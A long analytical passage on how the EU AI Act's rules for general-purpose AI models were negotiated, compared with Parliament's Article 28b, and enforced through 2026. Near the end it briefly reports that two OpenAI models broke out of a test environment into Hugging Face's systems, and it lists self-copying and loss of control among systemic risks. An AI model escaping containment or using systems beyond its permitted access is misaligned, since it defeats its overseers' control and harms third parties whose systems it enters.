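By then several governments, including the French and German ones, had come out against the tiers, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. Euronews (2023), drawing on Euractiv, reported that Parliament's side walked out of a meeting with the Council's representatives on a Friday, most likely 10 November. *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) places the deadlock on that date, and Euractiv warned the same day that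 the whole law was at risk. It was probably a technical meeting, since the presidency lists no political session between 24 October and 6 December and IAPP writes that parliamentary officials rather than members walked out.

The two sides met again on 14 November. That day Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green who worked on the bill, told TIME that the Council seemed to want "basically nothing for the smaller models" and perhaps some transparency for the bigger ones. She called that "an absolute no go". The next day Benifei described a possible compromise in which the law would leave out the models, and a future AI board and the Commission would write the rules later. "Delegating is not the desired scenario," he said, as quoted in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

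### The three governments' non-paper

On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint non-paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). The three governments said they had welcomed the Commission's proposal from the start and saw a need for comprehensive regulation, but they objected to rules for foundation models. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI and not in the technology, so the law should regulate general-purpose systems and their uses. Digital Watch reproduces the paper in *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*.

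Germany, France and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of binding duties and rejected "un-tested norms", according to Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023). Developers would publish model cards, which are short technical sheets describing a model's capabilities, limits, intended uses and the results of studies of its biases. A European body would draw up guidelines for the cards and check how companies applied them. The codes would follow the principles that the G7 countries had agreed in their Hiroshima process that autumn.

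According to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023), the governments would consider sanctions only after systematic breaches of the codes and a proper analysis of what had gone wrong. The authority would, however, make suspected violations public.

It is unclear how mandatory this was. Euronews understood the commitments as voluntary, though binding on any company that signed up. TIME understood that developers would have to publish the information but would face no penalty if they did not. On either reading, a company that published nothing would have risked little more than bad publicity in the first years.

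Some of the governments' reasons were good. Their point about uses followed the logic of the Commission's 2021 proposal, in which a system's risk depended on its purpose. They also fairly described the October plan as "un-tested norms", since its drafters had admitted that nobody could yet measure the capabilities they wanted to regulate.

They were also worried about their own companies. Bruno Le Maire, the French finance minister, said at the British AI safety summit in early November that "before regulating, we must innovate", and named the start-up Mistral AI as a promising company. Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, feared rules that very large firms could meet but smaller ones, such as the German developer Aleph Alpha, could not. He warned that Europe might have "the best regulation but no European companies". Volker Wissing, the German digital minister, told Reuters that Europe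 had "to regulate the applications and not the technology" if it wanted to compete at the top level.

France, Germany and Italy also objected to tiers. An earlier idea was to make the code binding only on the major providers, most of them American. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* explains that the governments feared customers would then trust the smaller European providers less and buy elsewhere, even though the exemption would seem to favour European start-ups. They preferred one light regime for everyone.

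France had once taken nearly the opposite view. In May 2022, when it held the Council presidency, it proposed requirements for such models regardless of how people used them, including rules on training data. Mistral was founded a year later, in May 2023, with Cédric O as an adviser. The timing suggests that the government changed its mind because it now had a national champion to protect, but in the meantime ChatGPT had also come out, and Parliament had written much more specific duties than the Council ever did.

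Outsiders know little about how united each government was. The main public advocates were ministers for the economy, finance and digital affairs, and the three countries developed their joint position around a meeting of their economic and business ministers in Rome in late October. In Germany each ministry runs its own field, so several of them have to negotiate the government's position on a broad law. Kirsten Rulf, who had negotiated the AI Act for the German chancellery, later told Tech Monitor that this was one reason Germany would find it difficult to decide quickly. German researchers also tried to change the government's position. On 28 November AI experts warned it in a letter that a weakened or failed Act would go down as "a historic failure".

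The three governments soon diverged. After the ambassadors met on 1 December, Table.Media's *AI Act: dispute over foundation models and GPAI before the trilogue* (2023) reported that France still opposed tough rules, that other countries were somewhat more flexible, and that Spain expected to bring all three back under a common mandate.

The positions of the other 24 governments are much harder to establish. Spain pressed for the tiers, and Agence Europe wrote of "several" opponents without listing them all. The presidency's notes refer only to delegations, without naming them.

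Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four governments that represent more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have close to half of the population, so they needed only one more country. No fourth government publicly joined them, but the presidency could not be sure in November that none would, and no presidency likes to outvote the three largest member states on a major law.

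### The replies

A Parliament official told Euractiv that the non-paper was "a declaration of war." Axel Voss wrote on X that Parliament could not accept it, although in April he had leaned towards the Council's approach. The centre-right and the left had disagreed about how heavy the duties should be, but both wanted them in the law.

Researchers and campaigners objected to self-regulation. Bareis, writing on Verfassungsblog, asked how a rule could be mandatory if nobody could enforce it, and pointed to years of corporate ethics guidelines that had mainly served to keep legislators away. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that exempting foundation models "goes completely against the European values of protecting the public".

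The other objection was about who would bear the costs, and it directly addressed the governments' concern for small firms. In their April brief, researchers had already pointed out that a firm at the end of the supply chain often cannot repair a flaw in the training data. Under a law that regulates only uses, that firm would still have to comply. The Mozilla Foundation used this argument to support the tiered approach. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, also wanted requirements for foundation models, according to Stanford CRFM (2023). Mistral complained of the compliance burden, and developers in the trade association DigitalEurope argued against two tiers.

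So small firms had no single interest. Start-ups that train their own models gain from light rules for model makers, while the far more numerous companies that buy access to someone else's model gain from strict ones. The governments' case depends on how much weight one gives to having any European model makers, which is a question of industrial policy more than of safety.

A group of researchers, think tanks and civil society organisations wrote a letter supporting Spain's plan, which they called a balanced refinement of Parliament's position (Open Markets Institute, *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach*).

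Stanford CRFM, whose researchers had tested companies against Article 28b in June, published its own compromise on 1 December. It described the proposal as a text the negotiators might agree on, not its ideal law. Because Parliament, Spain and the three governments all accepted some transparency, it proposed that every commercial provider should register its model and publish a report on data, computing power, capabilities, risks and evaluations.

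The researchers also tried to estimate what this would cost. They rated nearly every item as a "minimal cost", because developers already collect the information to run their business. They rated three items as "some cost": the data sources, the summary of the data, and the list of risks with the steps taken against them. They did not rate registration, because its cost would depend on how complicated the official form was.

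The estimate leaves out lawyers, a serious gap because disclosing data sources can expose a company to lawsuits. But it still weakens the claim that basic disclosure would put a start-up out of business.

Stanford CRFM disagreed with Spain about how to define the top tier. It wanted to use a model's actual impact on society, measured for example by the number of customers, applications built on the model or high-risk systems that depend on it, and to let the AI Office set the threshold. Impact is closer to what legislators care about than computing power, which is a poor predictor of how many people a model will affect. But computing power is easy to count before release, while providers would often not know their model's impact, especially if they let anyone download it.

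### The Commission's text and the road to 6 December

On 19 November, the day after the non-paper, the Commission circulated a compromise that replaced the term "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models" (Technology's Legal Edge, 2023). It kept two tiers, but the most powerful models would have only a non-binding code of conduct in addition to the basic duties. Members of Parliament discussed it with senior Commission and Council officials on 21 November. They reached no formal agreement, but two people who were there told TIME that further talks would centre on this text. TIME called it a setback for Parliament.

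The governments' experts met on 21 and 23 November to seek a common position. On 27 November the Council's and Parliament's teams made no progress on foundation models at another technical meeting, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

The next day the presidency sent the ambassadors a full legal text, printed in the Council of the EU's note of 28 November. It was firmer than the Commission's idea of a non-binding code because it put the duties in the law. A provider could show that it met them by following a code of practice that the Commission had approved, or by some other adequate means. The text included the codes that the three governments wanted, but as a way to comply with binding duties.

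The presidency assured the ambassadors that the text contained "only very limited obligations". For the top tier, now called models with "systemic risk", the obligations were more limited than in October, because the text no longer required external red-teaming or independent audits. Providers of these models would help the Commission prepare the codes, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against cyberattacks.

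A model would fall into that tier if its training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations or if at least 10,000 business users in the EU had access to it. The separate category of systems at scale was gone, and its count of business users now helped to classify models. The presidency also asked the governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models without systemic risk and the inclusion in the future codes of some wording on energy consumption.

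One part of the Council's general approach remained. Providers of general-purpose systems that customers could use directly for a high-risk purpose would have to meet adapted high-risk requirements, which the Commission would specify within 18 months.

The ambassadors approved a revised mandate on 1 December, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council's revised negotiating mandate* (2023). Spain could now negotiate on foundation models with the governments' backing, though France still objected.

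### The final session, 6 to 8 December

All sides were under time pressure because Parliament's elections were due in June 2024. The institutions wanted to finish the text by February so that the outgoing Parliament could vote on it. If they missed that date, the Act might not pass until early 2025. Spain's Council presidency would end on 31 December 2023, and without a deal by then, Belgium would have had to take over the file in the middle of a dispute.

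The deadline gave both sides a reason to agree. If the talks had failed, the three governments would have avoided rules on models. But they had said in their non-paper that they wanted the rest of the Act, and they would have been blamed for the failure. Parliament's negotiators also had a reason to settle, because a new Parliament might have had different priorities.

The talks began at 3 pm on Wednesday 6 December and broke off 22 hours later. Agence Europe reports that the negotiators had settled the rules on foundation models and general-purpose AI by then. Table.Media's *Trilogue on AI Act goes into extra time* (2023) quoted one participant who said that no open issues remained and another who vehemently disagreed. They may have been talking about the whole law, since the bans were still open.

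The negotiators resumed at 9 am on Friday, spent the day on bans, police use and national security, and announced a deal shortly before midnight, after more than 37 hours of talks. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach prevailed on models, while the Council had the upper hand on Friday. This sequence is consistent with Parliament giving ground on Friday's subjects in return for its approach on models, but does not prove it.

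On models, Parliament recovered part of what it had lost since October:

| | Landing zones, 17 October | Presidency text, 28 November | Deal of 8 December, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties for all models | Documentation, evaluation, information for downstream providers, copyright measures | The same, plus machine-readable marking of generated content | Documentation, copyright compliance, summary of training content |
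| Test for the top tier | Computing power expected of the best models of 2024–25, no figure | 10^26 operations or 10,000 business users | 10^25 operations |
| Extra duties for the top tier | External red-teaming, risk assessment and reduction, independent audits | Risk assessment and reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity | Model evaluation, adversarial testing, risk assessment and reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity, energy reports |
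| Codes | Voluntary, for good practice on risk | A way to show compliance | A way to show compliance |

Adversarial testing, or red-teaming, came back as a duty. The reports did not mention the October plan's vetted outside testers or independent audits. Model evaluation, which had been a duty of every provider, became a duty of the top tier only.

The training threshold fell from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, so it would cover more models, and sooner. The figure is the total number of operations used in training, though Agence Europe described it as a measure of computing speed. Open-source models would be exempt unless they posed a systemic risk or someone marketed them as part of a high-risk system.

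Compared with their non-paper, the deal was a clear defeat for France, Germany and Italy. They had wanted no binding rules for models, no tiers and no sanctions at first, but the deal included binding rules, tiers and sanctions. It was still weaker than Article 28b, because most providers no longer had to assess or reduce risks. The October plan had already limited those duties to the top tier and to systems at scale before the three governments made their opposition public, but their pressure probably helped to keep that limit in place.

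### The leak, French resistance and ratification

After the political agreement in December, staff still had to finish the legal text. The new Belgian presidency sent it to the governments on Sunday 21 January 2024, and Bertuzzi's leak followed the next day. Laura Caroli, a senior adviser in Parliament, then shared a cleaner, 258-page version. A Council official told Tech Monitor that the leaked document was an unofficial version from the technical talks. The official also said that two weeks was an exceptionally long time for governments to study a text before the ambassadors' vote, but Rulf thought the timetable was incredibly tight.

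France pushed for changes during those two weeks. IAPP, citing Bertuzzi, reported that France was considering whether it could form a blocking minority to win concessions on foundation models. Irish Legal News' *Text of EU's historic AI Act leaked* reported that France also wanted to delay the vote. Germany also argued for looser requirements on some points at the time, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*.

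Philipp Hacker, a law professor who works on AI regulation, told Tech Monitor that he thought France and Germany were unlikely to form a blocking minority. He said Germany would have to use up a lot of political capital, and others would rightly see the country as a destructive force. The two governments would also have needed at least two others to join them.

France still objected that the duty to publish a summary of training content was too broad and the threshold for systemic risk too low. It gave way on both, according to Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024), and on 2 February the ambassadors of all 27 governments approved the text. Agence Europe's source said there had been few last-minute changes. The public record shows no concession to France in the text.

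Parliament's two lead committees backed the agreement on 13 February 2024 (Inside Privacy, 2024), and the full Parliament adopted it on 13 March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Lawyers and translators then checked the wording and renumbered the articles. The provisions on classification, duties and codes of practice, labelled A to E in the November draft, now fall within Articles 51 to 56. The Council adopted the Act on 21 May.

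## What the final law asks of model makers, compared with Parliament's text

Articles 51 to 56 of the AI Act set the rules for makers of general-purpose AI models (GPAI models), the final law's term for what Parliament had called foundation models. Articles 51 and 52 explain when a model counts as one with systemic risk, the label for the most capable models. Article 53 lists the duties of every provider, and Article 54 requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, and Article 56 covers the codes of practice that providers can follow to show compliance.

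Parliament's Article 28b put nearly all its duties in one list for all model makers. The two texts can still be compared row by row, because they cover roughly the same companies. Parliament's text covered models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, while the Act covers models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. One of the Act's recitals (explanatory paragraphs that create no duties) adds a rough guide of at least a billion parameters, the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Genna (2024), in *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*, thinks legislators deliberately chose a very wide definition because a narrower one would have left out relevant businesses.

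### Duty by duty

The table uses the text the Council of the EU adopted in May 2024. The consolidated versions in the European Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 53* show that the Digital Omnibus changed neither article.

| Duty in Article 28b | What the final Act requires | Verdict | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify, reduce and document foreseeable risks | Only for models with systemic risk, and only for systemic risks | Diluted | Art. 55(1)(b) |
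| Use methods such as the involvement of independent experts | Nothing binding; outside testing is optional | Dropped | Art. 55(1)(a), recital 114 |
| Train only on datasets under suitable governance | Describe data sources, selection and bias checks | Diluted | Art. 53(1)(a), Annex XI |
| Reach appropriate performance, predictability, interpretability and corrigibility | Nothing | Dropped | No counterpart in Arts. 53 or 55 |
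| Test and evaluate the model | Full evaluation only for models with systemic risk | Diluted | Art. 55(1)(a) |
| Reach appropriate cybersecurity | Only for models with systemic risk | Diluted | Art. 55(1)(d) |
| Cut energy use, resource use and waste | Nothing | Dropped | No counterpart in Arts. 53 or 55 |
| Make energy use measurable | State known or estimated energy consumption | Diluted | Art. 53(1)(a), Annex XI |
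| Write technical documentation and instructions for downstream providers | The same in more detail, but most open-source models are exempt | Diluted | Art. 53(1)(a) and (b), 53(2) |
| Run a quality management system | Nothing | Dropped | No counterpart in Arts. 53 or 55 |
| Register the model in an EU database | Notify the Commission of models with systemic risk | Diluted | Art. 52(1) and (6) |
| Keep the documentation for ten years | Only the EU representatives of non-EU providers must do so | Diluted | Art. 54(3)(b) |
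| Tell people that they are dealing with AI | Duty of whoever provides the AI system | Dropped for model makers | Art. 50(1) |
| Build in safeguards against illegal content | Only where such content is a systemic risk | Diluted | Art. 55(1)(b), recital 110 |
| Publish a summary of copyrighted training data | Publish a summary of all training content | Kept and widened | Art. 53(1)(d) |
| Apply all of this to open-source models | Exempt from documentation unless they pose systemic risk | Diluted | Art. 53(2) |

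The final law kept one of Parliament's duties, diluted ten and dropped five. This count slightly understates Parliament's success because it ignores how much each duty matters. The documentation duty, for example, counts as "diluted" only because of the open-source exemption. For everyone else, Annexes XI and XII expand Parliament's one-line duty into a list of specific items. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, read the leaked text in January 2024 and described the new documentation duty as a concept taken from Article 28b. But Parliament doesn't deserve all the credit, since the high-risk requirements that the Council wanted to extend to general-purpose systems also included documentation.

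The Act also adds duties that were not in Article 28b. Every provider must have a policy for complying with copyright law and cooperate with the authorities. Providers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents. The maximum fine rose from Parliament's €10 million or 2% of annual turnover to €15 million or 3%.

### The line at 10^25 operations

Most of the diluted rows depend on which models count as having systemic risk. Article 51 presumes that a model does if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

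A common rule of thumb for the number of operations in training is 6 × parameters × training tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For each token the model reads, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter.

A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes out below the line:

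6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same text comes out well above it:

6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25

A model trained on 15 trillion tokens crosses the threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. In designs that use only some of them for each token, only the active parameters count.

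Unlike the formula, the legal count under recital 111 also includes fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data, meaning training text generated by another model. Suppose the 400-billion model generated a third of the smaller model's training text, or 5 trillion tokens. Generating text takes only the first two operations per parameter, so this adds 2 × (400 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24. The smaller model's total is then 1.03 × 10^25, just over the 10^25 threshold, although its size and the length of its training run are unchanged.

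Officials proposed the compute test in October 2023, and the final session lowered Spain's figure of 10^26 to 10^25. The presidency's published notes don't show who asked for the lower figure. Parliament is the more likely source, since a lower threshold covers more models and France complained afterwards that it was too low. The idea of tiers probably came from the Digital Services Act, according to Genna, who points out that legislators knew the market for online platforms well when they set that law's thresholds. They knew much less about the market for AI models when they set the compute threshold.

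Compute is a practical measure because providers reserve computing power before training starts, so they can tell whether a model will cross the threshold before they finish it. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that they will. Recital 111 describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations" of a model's ability.

Crossing the line also creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as the number of users, the quality or size of the training data and the tools the model has access to. The number of business users, which would have put a model in the top tier automatically under the November draft, remains one of these criteria.

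Genna objects that the definition behind the presumption is circular. A model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and its risks are systemic if they are specific to those capabilities. He worries that such vague criteria let the Commission conduct industrial policy by choosing which companies to designate. That is a fair criticism of how models below the compute threshold are designated, but it's less convincing for models above it, because their classification depends mostly on the threshold.

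The bigger problem is that the definition is tied to the most advanced models, but the compute threshold doesn't rise automatically as they improve. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* estimated in March 2025 that training at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies were developing such models. As chips improve, that much compute gets cheaper, and models far less capable than the most advanced ones cross the threshold. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when necessary through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts itself unless Parliament or the Council objects. The threshold was still 10^25 at the end of July 2026.

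### Risk reduction and outside experts

Parliament's Article 28b would have required every provider to look for foreseeable risks and reduce them. Article 55 of the final law binds only the providers of models with systemic risk, and it covers only systemic risks. These are risks that are specific to the abilities of the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely through the value chain.

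In the worked example, the maker of the 400-billion model has to assess and reduce systemic risks, while the maker of the 70-billion model does not. If the smaller model tends to give dangerous medical advice or rank job applicants unfairly, its maker has to do little more than supply documentation. A company that builds a hiring tool on it then has to deal with the bias under the rules for high-risk systems, which is the outcome the April 2023 brief was meant to prevent.

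For the top tier, the final law is about as demanding as Parliament's text and in places more concrete. Under *Article 55*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, providers must evaluate their models with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing. They must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Recital 110 lists many possible systemic risks, including help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, disinformation and discrimination.

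Parliament's reference to independent experts did not survive. Recital 114 leaves it to the provider to test its model "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing", and the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, a copy of the documentation list, lists only "internal and/or external adversarial testing", where applicable. A company can therefore do all its testing in-house. Parliament lost little in strict legal terms, since the reference was only an example, but a regulator could have used it to expect outside scrutiny as the normal case.

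The duty to prevent illegal content shrank in a similar way. Parliament wanted safeguards in every generative model. The only general basis for such a duty is now recital 110, which mentions the spread of illegal content as a possible systemic risk. The 2026 amendment added a narrow ban that works a little like Parliament's rule. Companies may not sell AI systems that foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, unless they have reasonable safeguards to prevent it. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and applies to finished systems rather than to models.

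### Data, energy and registration

Parliament wanted providers to train only on datasets whose sources and biases they had examined, and to take steps against the biases. The final law requires them to describe how they handled their data. Annex XI covers where the data came from, how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned it, and how it checked for unsuitable sources and "identifiable biases", where applicable. A provider that ran no bias check could arguably say so and still have complete documentation. Providers give the documentation to the AI Office and national authorities only on request, so the public doesn't see it.

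Since the 2026 amendment, developers of AI models may in exceptional cases use sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to find and correct biases, subject to strict safeguards. Parliament's Article 28b would have required them to look for biases, but the paragraph granting this permission states that it creates no such obligation.

Parliament had asked for models that use less energy and whose consumption operators can measure. The final law drops the duty to use less. Providers must state the model's known or estimated energy consumption, and if they don't know it, they may base the estimate on the computing power used. This is part of the documentation that Article 53 requires from all providers except those under the open-source exemption, although press reports on the December deal had listed energy reporting among the duties of the top tier. The Commission may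 adopt a common measurement method, which would at least make the figures comparable.

Parliament's least burdensome demand was that every provider register its model in an EU database, and it is surprising that this didn't survive. Under the final law, only providers of models with systemic risk have to notify the Commission, which must publish a list of these models and keep it up to date. There is no register of other models, so the AI Office has to find out for itself which companies the rules apply to.

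### Copyright and the summary of training content

Parliament did best on copyright. Its demand for a summary of copyrighted training data became Article 53(1)(d), which requires a "sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". The final version is wider, covering all GPAI models rather than only generative ones, and all training content rather than only copyrighted material. Providers therefore do not have to work out which of their data is under copyright, which was the main difficulty with Parliament's version.

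The training-data summary is less detailed than many authors had hoped. Under recital 107, it should be comprehensive rather than technically detailed, listing the main data collections and explaining the other sources in narrative form. Under recital 108, the AI Office checks whether a provider has published its summary but does not review the training data work by work.

The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. It has three parts: general information about the model and its data, a list of sources, and the steps the provider took to respect copyright reservations and remove illegal content. For text collected from the web, the provider lists the top 10% of domains by the amount taken, with a lower requirement for small firms. A newspaper can probably find its domain in the list, but a novelist whose book was in a large collection will learn only that the provider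 used the collection. Nina George of the European Writers' Council complained during the drafting of the Code of Practice that without a list of titles, authors can neither file complaints nor check whether companies respect their opt-outs.

Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a policy for identifying and respecting copyright opt-outs, a requirement Parliament had not asked for. A 2019 EU directive allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Rights holders can opt out by reserving their works, and companies then need permission to mine those works commercially. Taylor Wessing reads the result as a compromise in which the law confirms that the mining exception covers AI training but makes developers document enough for others to check whether they stayed within it. Genna notes that legislators did not decide whether rights holders should be paid.

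The negotiators also tried to reach companies that train models outside the EU. Recital 106 says that the copyright policy should apply wherever the training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage from laxer rules abroad. But the article requires only a policy "to comply with Union law", and copyright is normally governed by the law of the country where the copying happens. A provider that trained entirely in the United States therefore has grounds to argue that EU copyright law does not cover its training, and a court will probably have to settle the question.

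### Open-source and modified models

Parliament applied its duties to open-source models without exception. The final law exempts providers from writing the technical documentation and the information for downstream providers if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, architecture and information on its use. Non-EU providers of such models also don't need a representative in the EU. The copyright policy and the training-data summary remain compulsory, because publishing a model doesn't reveal what its maker trained it on. None of these exemptions apply to models that pose a systemic risk.

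Judging by the Stanford test of June 2023, the exemption mostly frees open developers from disclosure they already did well. They must still meet the copyright duties, on which most developers in the test fell short.

The exemption is also narrower than the usual meaning of open source. Providers lose it if they charge for the model, sell technical support for it or collect personal data in return for access, with a few exceptions. Genna points out that some open models come from a loose community, and it's not obvious who the provider is.

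The final law treats models with systemic risk more strictly because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The Commission's explanation of March 2025 suggests that providers may need to assess and reduce the risks before releasing such a model openly.

Companies that adapt someone else's model also got some relief. Parliament had wanted anyone who specialised a foundation model into a generative system to take on the extra duties for generative AI. Under the final law, a company that fine-tunes a model far enough to become a provider is responsible only for its own changes, for example by adding details of the new training data to the existing documentation. Not every modification makes a company a provider, and the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address which ones do.

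### The Code of Practice

The articles don't define an adequate evaluation or specify when a provider has done enough about a risk. The law leaves those details to a code of practice until European standards exist.

The AI Office organised the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text in four working groups, with comments from about 1,000 participants. They missed the law's deadline of 2 May 2025, and the final text came out three weeks before the duties started to apply on 2 August 2025 (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is meant only for models with systemic risk.

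Euronews reported 26 first signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI, and the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Anthropic also signed. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and names Meta as the most notable company to refuse. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed as of January 2026. In 2026 Meta signed a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, so reports that it has joined the EU's AI code may refer to that one.

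Article 53 reserves the presumption of compliance for harmonised European standards. The European Commission confirmed that following a code of practice does not create one, although Genna wrote in 2024 that it would. Signing a code gives companies a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, and the AI Office may take their commitments into account when it monitors them or sets a fine. Companies that don't sign have to use other adequate means to show that they comply.

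The Code partly restored outside evaluation. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test their models with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A company may skip the outside test if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if it searched for suitable evaluators and found none. This commitment is more specific than anything in Article 28b, but it applies only to companies that chose to sign, and Meta and the Chinese developers have not.

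### Did companies weaken the Code?

In spring 2025, while the drafters were working on the final version, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation based on insider interviews and lobby papers. It argues that large technology companies had better access to the drafters and used it to get a much weaker text.

The evidence that model providers had better access to the drafters is fairly strong. The drafters held separate workshops for providers, and 15 American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitees. About 350 other organisations could not unmute themselves or write comments in meetings, and had to submit questions in advance through an online tool, where participants voted on them. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, the organisers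 told them only minor changes were still possible.

Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in a private meeting in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed the model developers. That was true by headcount. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not require the drafters to include civil society and the providers got direct access in return.

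The groups also compared the drafts with what companies had asked for. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved from the systemic risks that every signatory must check to a list of optional ones, and the third draft moved it. On copyright, an early duty to carry out due diligence on datasets bought from others became a duty to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information".

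The identical wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated, but it doesn't prove that the drafters acted because of them. The companies argued that the drafts went beyond the AI Act. On discrimination they had a case, because the Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the most capable models, and small models discriminate too. The campaigners also had a case, because the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights and recital 110 names discrimination. Since the legal text supports both sides, the lobbying may well have been decisive. Eight current and former members of Parliament wrote to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen to express "great concern" about the change.

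The two groups asked the Commission and the AI Office for comment and had received no reply when they published. In February, after criticism from Meta and Google, Virkkunen had promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The official announcement, reproduced in *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, stresses that 13 independent experts wrote the Code and that academics, rights holders and civil society contributed, but it doesn't answer the complaint about unequal access.

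The investigation covers the drafts only up to March 2025. Under the final Code, signatories must always assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Discrimination did not return to that list, although signatories still have to consider whether their model poses other systemic risks. This is much weaker than Article 28b, which named fundamental rights among the risks every provider had to reduce.

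### The 2026 change to Article 56(6)

The Digital Omnibus rewrote Article 56(6), on codes of practice. In the 2024 version, the AI Office and the AI Board, where the member states are represented, together assessed whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission could then approve the code through an implementing act and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. National representatives vote on such acts, so governments would have had a formal say.

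Under the new paragraph, the Commission makes and publishes the assessment, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board". The paragraph also removes the power to give a code general validity. Replacing "AI Office" with "Commission" matters little, since the Act already defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission. More importantly, the governments now advise instead of jointly assessing, and they have lost their vote on approval.

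The change probably has little practical effect on companies, because they can still rely on a code to show compliance. But Article 53(4) still refers to providers that do not follow an "approved code of practice", while Article 56 no longer contains a procedure for approving one. Presumably a positive assessment by the Commission now counts as approval.

The Commission can still write common rules for providers itself if it finds a code inadequate, again through an implementing act.

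### From duties to enforcement

The duties for new models started on 2 August 2025, while providers of models already on the market got until August 2027. The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model developers see EU launch task force* that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and other signatories set up a task force with the AI Office during that year on how to apply the Code, and that the task force first met on 30 January 2026.

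The Commission's powers over model makers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, require access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to reduce risks, and take a model off the market. It can also fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes three new complaint channels: one for the public, one for downstream providers who think a model maker has broken Articles 53 to 55, and a confidential one for whistleblowers.

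The rules faced their first test in July 2026, before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. Article 55 already required providers to report serious incidents without undue delay. If Benifei's account is right, OpenAI either did not consider the break-in a serious incident under the Act or had not reported it by then.

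It is doubtful that the AI Office has enough staff for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 people just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The 2026 amendment entitles the Office to "adequate resources", but its funding still depends on the normal budget procedure.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, under the title "Simple request for information". In a December analysis, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the lawyer Mätzler found them less simple than the title suggests.

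## Duties along the value chain: from Parliament's Article 28 to Article 25 and its tightening in 2026

Articles 53 to 55 apply to companies that make models. Most firms that sell AI products build on someone else's technology, and if the result is a high-risk system, they must meet all the high-risk duties themselves. These include documenting the system, examining its data for bias, testing its accuracy and completing a conformity assessment, a check before sale that the product meets the law. Their supplier often has the information they need to do this. A firm that sells hiring software can measure whether its tool gives lower scores to applicants with foreign names, but only the model maker can trace the cause.

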